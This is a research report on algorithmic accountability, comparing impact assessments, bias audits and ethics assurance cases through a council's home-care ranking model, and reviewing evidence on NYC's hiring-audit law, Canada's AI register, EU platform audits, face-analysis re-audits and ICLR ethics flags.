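A test of the model's outputs can't show whether officers check its rankings, because the officers take no part in the test. If the auditor looked at 400 real decisions and found that officers had changed the model's ranking in only four, they might have read every file and agreed with the model, or they might have read almost none. A computer log showing that they opened 120 of the 400 files would be much better evidence. The auditor could also add fictitious applicants whose files contradict their scores and see whether anyone notices.

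Interviews might explain the behaviour. Hasan and colleagues recommend asking the staff who act on an algorithm's output how they use it and what training they have had. Bogen describes an open-ended study of an AI system in a hospital, which showed how important nurses were in interpreting and communicating its recommendations, a role that tests of the software alone would have missed.

Before the council starts using the model, nobody can observe how officers normally work with it. An impact assessment can include a prediction that busy officers will defer to the ranking, and a promise to prevent it. An assurance case can include a claim that officers will correct mistakes, but the evidence will be a written policy or a short trial. Someone has to check after the launch whether officers read the files.

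This matters particularly for people with dementia, because the officers are their main protection against the model's mistakes. Suppose officers recognise the urgent need in half of the missed cases they read. If they read every file, they would find 10 of the 20 people with dementia whom the model missed, and the share identified would rise from 60% to 80%. If they read 30% of the files, they would find about three, and the share would rise to 66%. An auditor who tested only the model would report 60% in both cases. To measure the difference, the auditor would have to test the whole service, with officers doing their normal work.

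### Performance that gets worse after a year

If the local hospital changes the records the model uses, the share of urgent cases in the top group might fall from 84% to 70% within a year. The original audit report would still be accurate about the earlier applicants it covered, but only a new test would reveal the decline.

The impact assessment may contain a promise to monitor the model. PRAISE requires an argument that someone will monitor each benefit and hazard for as long as the system is in use. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has similar guidance. Its *Annexe 5*, which is under review because of a change in the law, says that an assurance case should show how the organisation will monitor and reassess its safeguards. When the service opens, however, the only evidence that this monitoring will happen is a plan.

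The plan may check too few cases to detect the problem. In a sample of 20 urgent cases, the council should find about 17 in the top group if the model places 84% of urgent cases there, and 14 if it places 70%. But even if the rate were still 84%, a random sample of 20 would have 14 or fewer in the top group about one time in 11, so one poor result would be weak evidence of a decline. With 250 cases, a fall from 210 to 175 would be clear evidence.

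The council may also check only the people who receive care, who are easiest to follow because staff visit them regularly. The people whom the model wrongly ranked low aren't receiving care, so the council will hear about them only if they complain, apply again or end up in hospital. It could confirm that everyone at the top of the ranking needs help without noticing that it is missing a growing number of others.

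In a review of auditing research, Mökander recommends linking different types of audit into procedures that also cover a system's effects on users and society over time. For the council, this would mean repeating the nurses' visits every year and including people it had turned down.

### The objection that the council should not ration care this way

Some applicants may object to the ranking however accurate it is. They may think that nobody should lose care because of a score, or that the council should pay for everyone who needs help. An auditor can't assess either view, because judging how good a ranking is means assuming that applicants should be ranked.

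Assessors can record the objection in an impact assessment if they consult people who hold it, but they may struggle to do anything with it. Hasan and colleagues estimate each risk by multiplying the severity of the harm by its likelihood, then do the same for the closest alternative without AI. This is a sensible way to compare the risk of wrongly refusing care under the model and under the old waiting list. But an objection of principle has no likelihood to multiply, and comparing the model with a waiting list assumes that the council has to turn people away.

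Of the three methods, only an ethics assurance case requires its authors to answer the objection, and only if its top claim is about overall acceptability. Under PRAISE, they would have to show that nobody affected could reasonably reject the council's decision to use the model, and that applicants can consent to it or opt out. Opting out means little if the council is someone's only source of help. Porter and colleagues suggest that trusted regulators could consent on people's behalf when individuals can't. With Zhou and Chen's narrower top claim, the objection might never come up.

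Even in a full ethics assurance case, officials can avoid the objection of the person at the bottom of the ranking by assuming that the care budget is fixed. The format allows them to do this without an argument. If the budget is fixed, someone has to wait, and the objection is weaker because a different ranking would put someone else at the bottom. If the council could raise the budget, the objection is much stronger. Officials can fairly say that they don't control the budget, but elected councillors do, so the assumption should be prominent enough for councillors to debate it.

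### The three reviews compared

The table applies the six questions for comparing reviews to the council's service.

| Question | Impact assessment | Third-party audit | Ethics assurance case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is claimed? | The council considered these effects and promised these safeguards | The model met the 80% criterion | Using the model is acceptable, if the premises are true and the argument is complete |
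| About what object? | The planned service | Version 2 of the model, tested on one set of records | This council's use of the model, including the officers' work |
| When? | Before launch, with updates if the service changes | On the date of the test | From planning until the council stops using the model |
| By whom? | The council's project team and anyone it consults | An outside auditor whom the council chooses and pays | The council and the developer, with affected people if they follow PRAISE |
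| Against which standard? | A list of questions, usually without a pass mark | A criterion fixed in advance | Whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the use |
| What if the result is bad? | The council decides whether to add safeguards or stop | The council decides whether to fix or replace the model | The council decides whether to change or abandon the service |

Much of what each method misses lies outside the object it examines. The auditor can measure the model's accuracy precisely, but officers' habits and the decision to ration care are part of the service around the model. The consequences are similar in all three columns because the council commissions every review and nobody outside it has to approve the service. If the service could not launch until a regulator accepted its assurance case, as with offshore oil platforms, a bad result could stop the launch. An impact assessment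 or an audit could have the same effect if a law made it a condition of approval.

### An assurance case built from the other two reviews

Porter and colleagues say an assurance case can combine many kinds of evidence, "from dataset audits to impact assessments". They argue that most other tools deal with a single value, such as fairness or transparency, and don't help people weigh one value against another.

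The ICO describes a similar combination. A team takes its goals from an assessment of impacts and risks, argues that the system meets them, and gives auditors access to the supporting evidence. It can keep sensitive material in a restricted store for auditors and give the people affected by a decision a short summary. The council's case might include these four claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
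| The council has identified the people whom the ranking could harm | Impact assessment |
| The model identifies urgent need equally well in every group of applicants | Audit |
| Officers correct the model's mistakes | Impact assessment and audit |
| The council will notice if the model gets worse | Monitoring plan in the impact assessment |

This arrangement has an advantage over three separate documents. A promise that officers will read every file might look like a minor detail in an impact assessment, but in the assurance case a reader can see that protecting people with dementia depends on it. The combined case can still fail even if the auditor and the impact assessors worked carefully.

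### Evidence that answers a narrower question than the claim

An assurance case may include the claim that the model identifies urgent need equally well in every group. The auditor may have used health records to compare applicants with and without dementia. The result is then about people with a recorded diagnosis. People with undiagnosed dementia are counted in the comparison group, and those who gave up on the form are in neither group. The auditor's report may explain all this correctly. The mistake is using it in the assurance case as evidence for the broader claim.

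Safety cases for frontier AI can also present evidence without an argument connecting it to the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a template by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute for placing evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. They also object to calling a model safe because testers could not find a problem. They note that aircraft makers do test for bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step.

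The council could narrow its claim to people with a recorded diagnosis, or pay nurses to assess a sample of applicants for dementia and repeat the test. Narrowing the claim is cheaper, but the council then needs some other reason to believe the service is acceptable for everyone the claim leaves out.

### Two documents that rest on one unverified statement

The impact assessment and the audit both support the claim that officers correct the model's mistakes, but both may rest on a single statement by the care manager, who may not know what the officers do. The project team may have written in the assessment that officers read every file because the care manager said so. The auditor, working from the council's documents rather than observing staff, may then have cited the assessment as evidence of human oversight.

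Suppose each document has a one-in-five chance of being wrong about this. If their errors were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be one in 25. But both repeat the manager's statement, so the chance is still one in five. A reader who sees two references for a claim will probably assume the lower chance of error.

This is a particular danger when auditors check an organisation's own evidence instead of running their own tests. Lam and colleagues defend this approach partly because auditors may not be impartial about tests they ran themselves. That is a good reason to have one person do a calculation and another check it, but this separation doesn't help if nobody checks the original statement.

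Tracing each piece of evidence back to something a person observed or a computer recorded can avoid this problem. Here, that would lead to the log, which shows that officers opened only 120 of 400 files. The log would be stronger evidence than two references to the manager's statement.

### An argument that nobody updates

A year after the launch, the developer may supply version 3 of the model, and the council may start using it for people leaving hospital as well as people living at home. The assurance case would still support its claim about "the model" with an audit of version 2, and nothing in the diagram would show that the model and its use had changed.

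Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should cover a system's whole life, from early development until its owners stop using it. They repeat an established warning about "shelf-ware", a safety case that nobody uses after approval. They mainly criticise work on frontier AI that concentrates on the decision to release a model, but a council could make the same mistake with an ethics assurance case.

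A structured argument should be easier to update than three separate reports, because it shows which claims depend on which evidence. When version 3 arrives, the council has to retest the model's accuracy and check whether officers can still spot its mistakes. For people leaving hospital, it also has to reconsider who could be harmed and how. The budget assumption may not need to change.

Somebody still has to notice the change and understand the old argument. At the housing agency where Kim and colleagues tried their method, three successive teams had worked on the tool, and one of the tool's users struggled to answer questions about work done long before. The council could state the version and date in each claim and decide in advance what would trigger a review, such as a new version, a new group of applicants or a test result below 80%.

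### Should anyone give an overall verdict?

Sloane and Moss (2023), in *Assessing the Assessment*, describe audits and impact assessments as complementary practices that produce different forms of accountability. They want regulators and practitioners to consider how the two sets of findings complement each other. The home-care example supports this view. The auditor could use a carer's remark to decide which group to test, and the nurses' visits to measure the suspected effect. Applicants could then challenge the council both for ignoring an effect it had foreseen and for missing a standard. Commissioning both reviews doesn't guarantee this benefit, because the second adds almost nothing if both repeat what the care manager said.

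Lam and colleagues prefer narrow, checkable criteria, partly because such criteria let outsiders measure and compare audit quality. Bogen also sees advantages in specific tests because their results are easier to compare and act on. A broad inquiry gives an organisation more freedom to avoid topics that would embarrass it. EU law requires large online platforms to undergo annual audits, which end in a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Bogen doubts that these audits will lead to the right changes unless someone specifies how platforms should deal with particular risks. A verdict of "ethically acceptable" is vaguer still, and a council could publish it with little fear of being proved wrong.

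Even narrow questions can be hard to settle. Bogen describes an independent monitor's fairness review of lending by Upstart, an American company. The monitor and the company could not agree on how to decide whether an equally accurate model would disadvantage some groups less, because they disagreed about how to treat statistical uncertainty. Somebody also has to choose the criterion. The council's model identifies 84% of urgent cases overall but 60% of those involving people with dementia, so it passes if the 80% threshold applies to the total and fails if it applies to each group. Choosing where to apply the threshold is an ethical decision that the auditor's result doesn't justify.

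The best reason for an overall argument is that values conflict. The council might identify more people with dementia by giving the model people's full medical notes, but this would reduce their privacy. An auditor checking accuracy would favour the change, while one checking privacy might oppose it, even if both did their work perfectly. Porter and colleagues point out that standards don't currently resolve such conflicts, and perhaps can't, because the right answer depends on the setting. They don't claim that PRAISE is the only way to resolve them.

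The council can't avoid an overall verdict, because deciding to use the model amounts to one. An assurance case at least requires the council to give its reasons. The preference for checkable criteria is most convincing for the argument's lower-level claims, where the council should replace a claim such as "the model is fair to everyone" with one that a test could show to be false. The council should also publish the audit results separately from its ethical argument, so that an applicant who rejects its reasons for rationing care can still use the 60% figure to challenge a refusal.

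## Do required assessments and outside audits change what companies and agencies do?

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It began enforcing the requirement, Local Law 144, in July 2023. Researchers and state auditors have since learned a good deal about how many audits employers publish and how good those audits are, but very little about whether hiring has become fairer.

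### What Local Law 144 requires

The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, even though most of them get the software from another company. Under the official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer that uses a covered tool to fill a job in the city must:

- make sure that an independent auditor has calculated the tool's impact ratios within the past year, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two;
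- publish a summary of the results and the date it started using the tool;
- tell candidates who live in the city about the tool, and what it assesses, at least ten business days in advance.

The auditor cannot work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the software company. The city does not approve auditors, so the employer or the software company can choose one.

A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. If two employers use the same software to rank applicants, one that interviews whoever ranks highest needs an audit, but one that gives the ranking the same weight as a phone call with a recruiter does not. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of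 the tool is covered.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. An employer that uses a covered tool without the required audit or notice risks a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites in late 2023 as if they were looking for a job. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking for an audit report and a notice to candidates. After checking the students' findings and asking the employers for corrections, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices from 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit report.

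The other 253 weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software at all, and others may have decided that their software wasn't covered. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, put the report where the students didn't find it, never heard of the law, or commissioned an audit and kept it secret. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether a missing report means a breach or a system outside the law's scope.

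The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 267 employers used covered tools, which nobody outside the companies knows. Assuming all 14 that published a report did, the rate would be 70% if 20 employers used covered tools and 7% if 200 did. Some of the 14 may not have needed an audit. One published its report with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been right, but applicants have no way to check.

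Applicants are supposed to use the audit reports to decide whether to apply, but the reports were hard to find. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages in search of each one, and fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audit reports actually were.

### Why nearly all the first ratios were above 0.8

The reports in the Cornell study contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the four-fifths benchmark. The software may have treated groups fairly evenly, but Wright and colleagues think it unlikely that almost no employer had a tool with results below the benchmark. In a companion study, people who work in auditing said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several audit firms also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

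Employers have a reason to hold back a bad result. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue or prompt a federal investigation. By contrast, the city can fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation, or $547,500 a year, and only if it finds out. The evidence fits selective publication but doesn't prove it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, but it did not tell the researchers why and may have stopped using the tool.

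*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed a later and larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports published by early November 2024, and its results seem to differ from the earlier ones. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

Much of the difference may come from what the two teams counted. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and all 14 combinations contains 23 ratios. In the Cornell study, about 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8. If each of the 23 ratios had that same chance, independently of the others, 42% of audits would have at least one ratio below 0.8. Real ratios aren't independent, since the same applicants appear in several of them, but a small share of low ratios can still affect a large share of audits.

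### Audits with missing applicants

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and auditors leave those applicants out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90, but another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected them all, women's rate would be 63%, compared with 50% for men.

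Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. On the extreme assumption that all those applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure was still 28%. These are worst cases, so they can't show that the tools were biased, but they show that some of the published ratios establish little. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had missing data, and in several, those applicants far outnumbered the rest.

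The law also lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants. About 16% of the reports relied on it, and some auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their results can't show how a tool affects real people. Another auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

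The annual audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found make it hard to tell whether software improved. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024. Some employers posted the new report at the old one's web address, so a reader who hadn't saved a copy could no longer compare them. Many reports also gave no version number for the software. A higher ratio in the second year might mean that the developer had fixed something, or just that different people had applied.

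### The State Comptroller audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced New York City's AI hiring law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had examined 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

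*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these problems concerned the auditors' independence, their data and methods, the quality of the audits and how companies had published them. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. The department had mostly not followed its own investigation procedures or used the city's technology experts.

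The department had taken the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and every company on those lists had published an audit. It was therefore checking employers that had made some effort to comply. An employer that published nothing would probably attract attention only if somebody complained.

To complain, an applicant first had to suspect that software had played a part in the decision, and then get the complaint to the right office. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

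The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and closer checks of bias audits. It declined to look for violators unless someone complained, to study why there were so few complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The Comptroller's review led to promises about the employers that had already published something, but did little about null compliance.

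The department has since become more aggressive generally. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). These changes make penalties for missing audits more likely. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools, among other things, but a law firm's warning is not evidence that the city has imposed any penalties.

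### Employers that stopped using the tools

Some employers did change their practices by avoiding automated hiring tools. One told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to for jobs in New York, in order to comply with the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. This is a substantive change, and the prospect of an audit seems to have been enough to cause it.

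Applicants may not have benefited, because recruiters can discriminate too, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish impact ratios for their decisions. An employer could also escape the law by telling recruiters to give the software's score slightly less weight. This would reduce the software's influence only if recruiters followed the instruction.

The Comptroller's office has had a more visible effect on the city's own use of AI. By April 2026 the city had carried out some of the recommendations the office made in 2023, according to City & State (2026). It had defined what counts as AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing the risks of its tools. These are changes in procedure, although the city might have made some anyway as generative AI spread. Many of the risk assessments were still voluntary, and the city relied on its agencies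 to report which systems they used.

### Canada's assessments and its AI register

Canadian federal departments have a stronger duty to publish than New York employers. Since amendments in 2023, they must publish the algorithmic impact assessment and the peer review's findings before launching a system, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Departments with older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026). In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa observed that some of these assessments are on the government's open data website, though all of them are supposed to be.

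In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems, which looks like a good way to find the missing assessments. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. But dividing the number of published assessments by 409 would greatly understate compliance, because many of the systems don't need one:

- About 44% were still in development, and the directive exempts systems in a test environment.
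- About 39%, or 160 systems, were in full use. Only those that make or support administrative decisions need an assessment, and many of the register's systems translate, search or summarise documents.
- Some 86% were for internal use. That alone doesn't exempt a system, because software that only officials see may still help them decide whether someone gets a visa.

To find the true number, someone would have to check each entry for what the system contributes to decisions. This is difficult because, as Das and colleagues found, the descriptions emphasise technical capabilities and efficiency, and rarely explain how staff use the results or what training they receive. The fields the researchers list include the system's users, developer and data sources, but not its impact level or a link to its assessment.

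The register also can't serve as an independent check. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled it from existing records, including the impact assessments, so a system that was never assessed had one fewer way of getting into the register. More than 150 federal organisations don't appear, and a reader can't tell whether they have no AI or no records of it. This ambiguity resembles null compliance in New York, although the Canadian government, unlike the city, could resolve it by asking its own departments.

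The government called this register an early version for gathering feedback. A second version is due by the end of 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. It is supposed to cover quality assurance and how departments identify and reduce bias. Adding a link to each system's assessment, as Scassa recommended, would be a simple way to show which systems have one.

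### How Canada assessed its visa triage system

One of the published assessments covers software that sorts temporary visa applications from people outside Canada. The software ranks applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, but it can't refuse anyone. An officer makes the final decision on every application and doesn't see the rules the software used.

The immigration department's answers put the system at Level II, or moderate impact, and rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. They collected 3,227 posts from five forums about immigration to Canada. About 5% of the posts were specifically about these visas.

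Applicants mostly wrote about waiting and about guessing what officers wanted. One saw the expected processing time rise from around 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but feared that a second refusal would harm their chances later. A delay could make her parents miss the birth, though an official might call the delay reversible, as with a late benefit payment.

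These posts are not evidence that the software caused harm. Officers make all the refusals, and delays can have many causes, including a shortage of staff. The software may have shortened the wait for people with simple applications. People who post on Reddit are also not typical of all applicants. The study criticizes the quality of the document, because an assessment that concentrates on who makes the final decision can overlook how the wait affects people.

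The peer review is a rare record of how a department responded to outside advice. The system uses decision trees, which sort applications through a series of simple rules. Reviewers from the National Research Council, a federal research agency, praised the trees because people can follow them, and also suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks. The department kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain.

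The review did not change the system on this point, and that may have been the right result. A more complex model might have sorted applications more accurately, but applicants already struggle to understand decisions about their visas. The share of recommendations an organisation accepts is therefore a poor measure of how seriously it takes a review. A better measure is whether it gives a good reason for the ones it rejects, as the department did here.

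The directive can only affect systems that a department considers within its scope. Since 2018 the same department has used Chinook, a tool that condenses visa files so that officers can decide faster. Immigration lawyers worried that officers were relying on the summaries and giving generic reasons for refusals. The department replied that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. But a summary that leaves something out can influence a decision, whether or not the software counts as AI.

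### Platform audits and risk assessments in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act makes it harder for audited companies to stay silent. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year and pay for an independent audit. A platform that gets anything other than a "positive" verdict has a month to write an implementation report explaining how it will follow each recommendation or why it won't. It must then publish the audit and the report.

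Readers can therefore see both the criticism and the platform's answer, which New York's law doesn't provide for. But in its answer, the platform only reports what it has done or intends to do. If it agrees to test how its recommendations affect teenagers, the next year's auditor can easily check whether it ran the tests, but needs evidence about what teenagers see to find out whether it acted on the results.

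The clearest change under the Act so far followed a missing risk assessment rather than an annual audit. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain called TikTok Lite, which rewarded users for activities such as watching videos. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission said TikTok had not done so, and raised concerns about addiction, particularly among children. It opened a formal case and threatened to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended the programme itself within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

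TikTok quickly made a real change to its product. The duty to assess gave the Commission a definite breach to cite, and the threat of suspension probably persuaded TikTok to act. The case doesn't show that writing a risk assessment changes a company's decisions, since the Commission's complaint was that TikTok had launched without one.

### Face analysis before and after a public audit

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated an earlier test of face analysis software, which nobody has managed to do for New York's hiring software. *Gender Shades* had reported the results of 2017 tests on products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, naming the companies. In August 2018, for their paper *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' updated products on the same photographs. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.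 The table gives the share of darker-skinned women whose gender each product got wrong.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit improved by 18 to 30 percentage points. IBM's product still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women. The two companies that the audit had not named did worse than all three.

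The results are also some evidence that the audit caused the improvement. If face analysis had been improving everywhere, Amazon and Kairos should also have had low error rates by 2018. The timing fits too, since all three named companies released new versions within months of learning the results. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded the data it used to train and test its product.

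But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so the study can't show that they improved less. If Amazon's error rate had been 51% in 2017, it would have fallen by about as much as Microsoft's without any public criticism. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name. Microsoft and IBM might have been readier than Kairos, a much smaller company, to fix such a problem even if nobody had exposed it. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to test all five products in 2017 and publish the results for only some of them.

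The three companies also knew in 2018 that the researchers had used official portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A developer could improve its system's performance on such portraits more than on other images, such as blurred ones from a security camera. Testing the systems on a second set of photographs that the companies had never seen would have shown how far the improvement extended beyond such portraits.

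## Do ethics reviews change what developers and researchers build?

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where other researchers review each paper and advise the organisers whether to accept it. The largest conferences now also let reviewers formally mark a paper with an ethics flag if it raises an ethical concern, such as a dataset that exposes private information. Reviewers can do this before anyone has turned the research into a product, so a flag could in principle change what gets built.

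Most conferences keep rejected papers private unless the authors agree to release them, but the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes every submission along with its reviews. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) could therefore look at the same papers again after they had been criticized, as Raji and Buolamwini had done with face analysis systems.

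### What happened to 446 flagged papers

Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found ethics flags on 2,498 of them. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers then searched for later public versions. Because authors often change a paper's title, scope or list of co-authors, the researchers read each likely pair of submission and later version, and kept 446 pairs.

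For each pair, they found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and put the result in one of five categories. For example, if a reviewer objected that a dataset of social media posts included people's names, adding a paragraph about privacy would be a change of wording, deleting the names would be a change of method, and restricting who could download the data would be a change of procedure.

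| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In total, 76 papers (17%) had a substantive change. Some authors removed identifying details or added safety tests. Others obtained consent or ethics committee approval, or changed how they released their data.

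A change of wording is sometimes the right response. If a reviewer asks whether the people who labelled the data consented, and they did, the authors only need to add a sentence saying so. In six of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues studied more closely, the authors were following the relevant practice before the flag. The 83% of papers without a substantive change therefore probably include some that didn't need one.

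### What the authors said and did

The researchers read everything that reviewers and authors wrote to each other in the 25 cases. Authors often answered the ethical criticism at length while the reviewers could still raise their scores. Some made partial concessions but left them out of the next version, which they submitted to a different conference with different reviewers.

Usually only one of the three to five reviewers raised the concern. In at least one case, that reviewer gave the paper a 6, while the others, who did not mention ethics, gave it a 4 or a 5, so fixing the ethical problem would have done little to get that paper accepted.

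Nishi and colleagues invited one author from each of the 25 papers to an interview, and three accepted. One said that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared reviewing to a "coin flip". The third accepted several criticisms as "fair points" but thought the main one was "really about my presentation". Three interviews can't show what researchers in general think, especially since authors who resented their reviews may have been more willing to talk.

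In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of ethics review at security and privacy conferences, some participants, especially junior researchers, said that authors received no feedback on what they had written about ethics. Without feedback, authors get no new reason to change their work.

### Why 17% is not the effect of the flags

The ICLR result doesn't show that flags caused 17% of authors to change their research, partly because Nishi and colleagues traced only 24% of the rejected or withdrawn papers. Some of the other authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would be a very large effect. Others may have given up for unrelated reasons, or published a version that the search missed. The share with a substantive change would fall to 4% if none of the 1,411 untraced projects changed and rise to 80% if all of them did, though neither extreme is plausible.

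The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, most of which ICLR presumably accepted. Their authors may have fixed the problem while the reviewers still had some power over them.

Some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the flag. The third interviewee's team recruited 5,000 people for another round of labelling, although the interviewee saw the main criticism as a matter of presentation. Someone comparing the two versions would see the extra work without knowing why the team did it.

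The study also did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones, whose authors also add tests and tidy up their data between submissions. If 10% of similar unflagged papers had changed in the same ways, the flags would account for only about seven of the 17 percentage points. If 17% had, the flags would have made no difference. Often only one reviewer notices a concern, so many papers with similar problems probably went unflagged. Tracing those papers as well would give a much better estimate of the flags' effect.

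The 83% is easier to interpret, because a flag can't have changed methods and procedures that stayed the same. If the papers were coded correctly and describe the work accurately, flags changed the research in at most 17% of the traced cases. But flags may have affected the authors' later projects, and other researchers may have avoided a questionable dataset because they expected a flag, much as some New York employers avoided using hiring software because of the audit law.

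### A review that holds back the grant

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, takes place before the research starts and controls access to grant funding. American universities already have boards that protect study participants, but under federal rules those boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the results. The Stanford review covers those effects. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme must also submit a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them.

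If the programme wants to fund the project, a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy reads the statement and may ask for a response. The programme doesn't release the money until the review is complete. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the programme makes the final decision.

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year, in which it reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond, and eventually supported all 41. It raised at least one risk that the researchers had not mentioned in 26 of the 35 small projects.

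One large project was to develop AI tutors. The panel asked whether the software would replace teachers or neglect the students most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design it on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room, and to test it with diverse groups of students. Another team wanted to measure stress at work without attaching anything to the body, and the panel worried that employers would use the technology for surveillance. The team explained how it would protect its own data and promised to discuss privacy in all its papers. The panel accepted this response, although the promise about papers would count only as a change of wording in the ICLR study.

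Afterwards, 15 of 26 respondents (58%) said that the review had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, which is wide because the sample is small. The interval allows for chance but not for the 12 of the 35 small projects from which nobody replied. If one person from each of those had answered, the share would have been between 39% (if all had said no) and 71% (if all had said yes).

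Many of those who reported an influence never had to respond to the panel. The panel approved 20 respondents' projects without further discussion, and 11 of those respondents said the review had affected their design. Four of the six who had to respond said the same. For some, writing the statement may have been enough. One engineer said the team didn't want to be "embarrassed" by overlooking an obvious harm, which gave it a reason to spend two hours thinking of bad ways to use its technology.

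The interviews suggest less influence than the survey does. Of 16 researchers, four named something specific they had changed. One team was considering making privacy its main research question, and another researcher had changed how the project worked with local experts. Six more expected the review to shape their work later. Five reported no change, and one said the panel's advice on collecting data had come too late because the data already existed.

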